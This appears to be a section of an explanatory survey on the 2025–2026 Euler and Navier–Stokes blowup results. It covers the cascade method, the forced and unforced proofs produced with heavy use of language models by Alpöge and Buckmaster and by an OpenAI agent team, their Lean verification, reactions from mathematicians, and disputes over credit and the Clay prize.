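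In their companion paper, *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) responded to OpenAI's blowup, which has a smooth force. They proved that a flow with two features of OpenAI's example, an exactly axisymmetric core and particular limits on how fast the flow grows, cannot blow up if the force is analytic. An analytic force is so regular that its values in any small region determine it everywhere. OpenAI's force is not analytic, so the theorem does not contradict OpenAI's result. Zero force is analytic, however, so the theorem rules out a blowup that has both features and no force.

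### What other mathematicians thought

Vlad Vicol told Scientific American that the route to Navier–Stokes "would really require a miracle" for axial symmetry. Frank Merle, who had helped make the same strategy work for compressible fluids, said that the February paper "shows that the method, as it stands, does not work".

Neither dismissed the search for Euler blowups. Vicol said that finding one in infinite space would be "an incredible achievement", perhaps "within the reach of this program". Pedram Hassanzadeh, a fluid dynamicist at the University of Chicago, thought the September 2025 work was significant but said in Physics World that an Euler singularity "doesn't answer the big question" about Navier–Stokes.

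Córdoba had a technical reason for his relief that the networks could not yet handle the Euler equations without a wall. He told Quanta Magazine that the candidates they had found "are unstable, but not that unstable." The team largely agreed that the case without a wall was the next obstacle. Wang, Bennani and colleagues list it as a key remaining challenge and say they would need to know more about what such solutions look like before they could design a network to find them. Buckmaster answered that the team was building "a robust tool to find things that are very hard to find".

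This fits Gómez-Serrano's description of the project as isolating the difficulties one by one. By that standard the 2025 paper succeeded, because it dealt with instability, one of the main difficulties. Fefferman, who was not involved, said that instability "no longer prevents the discovery of the singularity". The circulation theorem was a problem for the next stage of the plan.

Steve Shkoller, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, objected to self-similarity itself. He thought searching for a fixed shape ignored the constant turnover of fluid passing through it, as water passes through an ocean wave. In *Incompressible Euler Blowup Below the C^{1,1/3} Threshold* (March 2026), he used this idea to prove an Euler blowup in infinite space. Fluid near the axis is swept outwards, and fluid that started even closer replaces it.

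His result is a good reason to look beyond self-similar shapes, but it does not show that searching for them will fail. His starting flow is rough and has no swirl. Earlier theorems rule out blowup in flows without swirl if they are smooth enough, so his mechanism cannot work for smooth data without some addition. Vicol's warning about friction probably also applies to it.

On the Lean forum, where users had been sceptical of the El País article, users mostly commented on the September 2025 paper's presentation. In the thread Nguyễn had started, David Michael Roberts complained that some of the language was "not mathematician-speak". Jason Rute thought the sentence Roberts had quoted made sense in the context of numerical simulations. Alex Meiburg felt the paper was aimed at people interested in machine learning, and hoped for a follow-up about the solutions themselves. The paper's first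 version left out many details, which the team promised to add in a supplement.

Vicol's more hopeful prediction received some support from a different team in September 2026. In *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³*, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026) used a PINN to find a candidate singularity for the Euler equations in infinite space. Training consistently failed when they required the mirror symmetry common in earlier searches, and succeeded when they let the singularity travel along the axis.

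They also tested the method on a family of equations that differ in how strongly the flow carries vorticity along, from 0% to 100%, where they become the Euler equations. Hou and colleagues had simulated the same family and seen the self-similar blowup at up to 30% strength, but not at 40%. The network found approximate profiles at strengths up to 100%, which supports Buckmaster's argument for removing time from the problem.

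Ganeshram and colleagues have not finished proving that their candidate is a real blowup. They could guarantee only that its largest residual was of order 10⁻³, and many of the estimates needed for a stability proof still have to be checked by computer. When they let γ vary, it settled close to 1/2, the smallest value the February theorem allows. Friction is not negligible at that value, so even a completed proof would not give a Navier–Stokes blowup.

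## How the problem was solved in autumn 2026

Between 7 September and 20 November 2026, two groups published five blowup proofs, all with heavy use of language models. One group was Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, joined by Matei Coiculescu for one proof. The other was a team at OpenAI.

| Released | Who | Equations | Outside force | Fefferman's statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Euler | smooth | none |
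| 8 September | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes | smooth | proves C and D |
| September | OpenAI | Euler | none | none |
| 20 November | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu | Euler | none | none |
| 20 November | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Navier–Stokes | none | refutes A (infinite space) or B (periodic box) |

The September proofs for the Euler equations grew out of an idea that two Spanish mathematicians had developed with pencil and paper.

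### The cascade of layers

Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, one of the rivals Gómez-Serrano had named, spent several years constructing blowups from infinitely many layers of motion, each finer than the one before. The flow is smooth after any finite number of layers and blows up only when all of them are added together.

To explain the method, Tao writes the equation of motion as N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f the outside force. Each stage turns one solution into another:

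```
before:  N(u_lo) = f_lo
after:   N(u_lo + u_hi) = f_lo + f_hi
```

1. Start with a smooth flow, u_lo, that solves the equation with a smooth force, f_lo.
2. Add u_hi, a faint ripple in a small region, much finer than anything in u_lo.
3. Let the existing flow amplify the ripple, which grows exponentially.
4. Just before the blowup time, when the ripple has come to dominate the motion, treat the whole flow as the new u_lo and add a finer ripple.

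The ripples have almost no effect on the larger flow that feeds them. Tao (2026) pointed out on Mastodon that this distinguishes the method from convex integration, an older technique that also adds many fine oscillations.

Small ripples can produce a singularity because a very fine ripple can be both shallow and steep. Suppose the first ripple is 0.01 × sin(1,000x), whose steepest slope is 10, and the second is 0.0001 × sin(1,000,000x), whose steepest slope is 100. If the pattern continues, the heights add up to just over 0.01 while the slopes grow without limit. In an Euler cascade, the velocity's gradient therefore has to become infinite, but the speed can stay finite.

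The stages also get shorter. If a ripple grows at a rate equal to the slope of the layer before it, it takes about 1.4 units of time to grow a millionfold when the slope is 10, 0.14 when it is 100 and 0.014 when it is 1,000. If the slope keeps rising tenfold at each stage, infinitely many stages take about 1.5 units in total.

The difficulty lies in the force, because each ripple solves the equation only approximately and the error has to go into f_hi. The error oscillates as fast as the ripple, so each derivative multiplies its size by the ripple's frequency. If the error's size is the frequency to the power −3/2, then at a frequency of 10⁴ the error is 10⁻⁶, its first derivative is 10⁻² and its second derivative is 100. At a frequency of 10⁸, the second derivative is 10,000. The total force then has a continuous first derivative but no second derivative.

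Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's force for the Euler equations was about this rough. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* reviews their result and states that the force has just under one and a half derivatives. (Half a derivative is a measure of how abruptly a function can vary.) Fefferman's statements C and D require a force with derivatives of every order, so a proof of either one needed a smoother force.

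Closing it requires the error to shrink faster than every power of the frequency. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had done this for the simpler porous-media equation by making each layer a more accurate approximation than the one before. If the tenth layer's error is its frequency to the power −10, the eleventh's is its frequency to the power −11, and so on, then any given derivative is large for only finitely many layers. Nobody had done the same for the Euler equations.

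### The forced Euler proof

Buckmaster and Alpöge started from this work about a year before they published. By Buckmaster's account, progress was slow for most of that time. They worked through the literature, improved some preliminary results and obtained a porous-media blowup with a smooth force. On 15 August 2026, they obtained blowups with smooth forces for the Boussinesq and Euler equations. They finished checking the Euler proof in Lean on 22 August.

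They used several language models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The humans chose the problem and the method, and Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea. A model wrote the first version of the proof. Tao quoted the pair as calling it "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics". They spent the next few weeks trying to understand it and make it readable.

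They released the results on 7 September, earlier than they wanted, because they had learned OpenAI was about to announce a Navier–Stokes proof. The theorem settles none of Fefferman's statements, but Tao thought their version of the cascade had "a high likelihood" of extending to Navier–Stokes. The pair believed they had already proved blowup for a fluid with friction weaker than ordinary viscosity, but they held back the paper because its Lean check had not finished.

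### OpenAI's forced Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI began on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It had started training a new internal model four days earlier, and it assigned copies of that model to all the open Millennium problems and a few others. These agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. The researchers gave different groups different versions of each problem, so some tried to prove that Navier–Stokes solutions stay smooth (A and B) while others looked for a breakdown (C and D).

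The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished on 5 September after 88 hours, the equivalent of about a century of continuous work by one agent. By OpenAI's count, the agents produced about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) while solving the problem. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. OpenAI announced the result on 8 September.

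People helped the model solve the problem. Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that its model had only been given the problem statement. He then learned that a whole team had worked on the problem, tried several approaches and given the model easier problems first. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone and noted that the paper lists OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together.

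OpenAI proves that, for any positive viscosity, some smooth force can drive a fluid from rest to infinite speed at time t = 1. Both the force and the moving fluid stay inside a fixed, bounded region, and the total kinetic energy stays finite. This proves statement C, which concerns infinite space. Because the motion stays within that region, the construction also fits inside a periodic box, which proves statement D.

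At the centre of the flow is a shrinking vortex. Fluid spirals inwards towards an axis and escapes along it in both directions. As the fluid moves inwards it spins faster, like a skater pulling in their arms, while friction carries some of the spin back out. With τ for the time left before the blowup, the core's dimensions and its greatest speed scale as:

```
radius ~ τ^(1/2)      height ~ τ^(1/2 − h)      speed ~ τ^(−1/2 − h)

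with h a fixed number between 0 and 1/100
```

The core's energy scales as τ^(1/2 − 3h), so it shrinks to zero.

If h were zero, the core would keep exactly the same shape, and rotation and friction would stay in the same proportion. With a small positive h, rotation slowly grows stronger relative to friction, and the core stretches into an ever thinner column, which OpenAI compared to spaghetti. The stretching is extremely slow. Even if h were as large as 1/100, the remaining time would have to shrink by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ for the ratio of height to radius to grow tenfold.

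This mechanism includes friction from the start, whereas Gómez-Serrano's team had planned to add it to a frictionless blowup. In June, Scientific American had quoted Vlad Vicol, one of the plan's critics, as saying that a Navier–Stokes blowup would have to involve "some kind of interplay" between friction and flow. OpenAI's vortex has such an interplay because friction remains as important as the inward flow throughout.

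The vortex alone does not prove the theorem, because the equations do not balance in the ring-shaped region where the core meets the calmer fluid outside. The force needed to balance them becomes infinite at the blowup time. OpenAI cancels the infinite part by adding rapid oscillations, or pulses, that move momentum within the fluid.

An exponentially small outside force starts each pulse. The pulse then grows by drawing energy from the vortex, where neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds. These speed differences also shorten the pulse's wavelength until friction outweighs the growth and the pulse dies away.

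A pulse can move momentum even though its own velocity averages to zero around the ring. Suppose fluid moving outwards spins slightly faster than average, and fluid moving inwards slightly slower. The outward flow then carries out more spin than average and the inward flow brings in less, so both contribute to a net outward transfer of spin. Similarly, the velocities +1 and −1 average to zero, but their squares average to 1.

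The missing momentum has two components, one around the axis and one along it, so OpenAI uses two families of pulses that carry them in different proportions. It places the pulses at smaller and smaller scales as the blowup approaches. Further corrections remove the remaining errors one order at a time, until the outside force has derivatives of every order even at the moment of blowup.

In *Claves del programa matemático español en la respuesta de la IA* (2026), the Spanish news agency Europa Press described Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's layer cascade as the basis of the solution. This is true of the Euler results but overstates the cascade's role in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, where the singularity comes from the nearly self-similar vortex and the pulses only repair the balance of forces. The pulses resemble the cascade in that a larger flow amplifies small ripples at ever finer scales,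 but the OpenAI paper's survey of earlier work doesn't mention either mathematician.

OpenAI's separate Euler proof is much closer to the cascade and shows how to remove the force. At each stage it adds a fine ripple to a smooth flow, as Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa did, but then corrects the ripple until the new flow satisfies the Euler equations exactly, so no error remains to put into a force. The ripples must instead be present in the starting flow, and be so small that the flow is still smooth with all of them included. The fluid then amplifies them one after another, and the velocity gradient becomes infinite in finite time.

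Two weeks after the announcement of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that many mathematicians were disappointed by how little they could learn from it. Tao had argued the day before the announcement that solving such a problem is only a proxy for understanding the mathematics, and that without that understanding even the Navier–Stokes problem matters much less than popular accounts suggest.

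### The unforced proofs of November

OpenAI's theorem left open whether a fluid can blow up without an external force. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster published a proof that it can. They first computed an approximate blowup numerically, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. The proof comes with a Lean version, and Tao summarised the proof strategy the day it was published.

The approximate solution is discretely self-similar, which means that its shape repeats at certain moments but can change in between. A blowup of this kind in a fluid with friction has the form:

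```
u(x, t) = (T − t)^(−1/2) U(y, s)

with  y = x / (T − t)^(1/2)   and   s = −ln(T − t)
```

Here T is the blowup time, y is the position in coordinates that shrink with the flow, and the pattern U repeats whenever s increases by a fixed amount. For example, if the pattern repeats each time the remaining time falls to a quarter, it reappears at half the size and twice the speed. In an exactly self-similar blowup, U would not depend on s. The 1996 theorem of Nečas, Růžička and Šverák covers only that simpler case, so it does not rule out a pattern that pulsates as it shrinks.

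Tao called this "one of the expected paths" to an unforced blowup. It resembles the approach Gómez-Serrano's team had been testing on simpler equations, except that the equations include friction from the start. The bound on γ that had undermined the team's plan was therefore no obstacle here, where γ is exactly 1/2.

Buckmaster had already given a talk in July on computer-assisted proofs of self-similar blowup, the abstract of which theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on Mastodon. So he had experience of both the cascade and numerical routes when he and Alpöge turned to the unforced problem.

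Tao described the November theorem as a blowup in three dimensions, without saying whether it refutes statement A or B. He considered the paper only technically readable and said it still needed work to become a properly written proof.

The Euler proof that Alpöge and Buckmaster released the same day with Coiculescu was further along. Tao called it human-readable, and it also has a Lean version. OpenAI had already proved the same result, an unforced Euler blowup, in September, but the new proof is still useful because mathematicians can learn more from a proof that people have made readable.

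Both groups used language models that write mathematical arguments and code, rather than physics-informed neural networks. The November proof relied on a numerical solution, so computing a candidate first was still a good strategy, whatever software produced it.

### Credit and the prize

Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about how the September proof came about. Buckmaster says OpenAI began only after hearing about his work with Alpöge, and then solved a version of the problem, with a smooth force, that almost nobody else was pursuing. The pair had put their drafts into Codex, and he says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them. He says he does not know whether the company used their data and is not accusing anyone. OpenAI accepts that a rumour prompted its effort but denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication. At first it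 said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It has also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. The two methods differ enough that OpenAI probably did not copy the argument, but the differences do not settle whether the pair's data helped indirectly.

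OpenAI recognised the pair's priority on the forced Euler result. It also credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who welcomed this, according to Diario de León's *Los matemáticos españoles celebran el reconocimiento de OpenAI* (2026). The two said that they and the company had not contacted each other. Buckmaster said Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

OpenAI has said it will not claim the $1 million. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded the prize to anyone. In its latest known statement, on 11 September, it said it would pay particular attention to whether the solution depends "crucially" on earlier findings (Europa Press, *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende*, 2026). That could matter to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, although the case for them is weaker if the judges look only at the mechanism of OpenAI's proof. The institute's two-year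 waiting period rules out an award before September 2028.

### The DeepMind team afterwards

Buckmaster had led the neural-network project with Gómez-Serrano, but by early September 2026 he was describing his work with DeepMind as a past collaboration. He said it had involved a formal agreement between institutions, whereas his work with Alpöge was purely personal. Neither he nor DeepMind seems to have said publicly when or why his part in the collaboration ended. That part may have overlapped with the cascade work, which he had begun about a year earlier.

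The project apparently continued for some time. In June 2026 Scientific American still described the team as working towards a proof of its candidate for a fluid in a cylinder, and Brown's August profile of Gómez-Serrano treated the search as ongoing. DeepMind does not seem to have published anything on the Navier–Stokes problem since OpenAI's announcement.

Ganeshram and colleagues, a different team, released their neural-network candidate for the Euler equations at almost the same time as Buckmaster and Alpöge's forced proof. Tao (2026) attributed the timing to "sheer coincidence". He described searching for a candidate by simulation or machine learning as the more "mainstream" approach.

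No public comment by Gómez-Serrano on any of the autumn's proofs has come to light.
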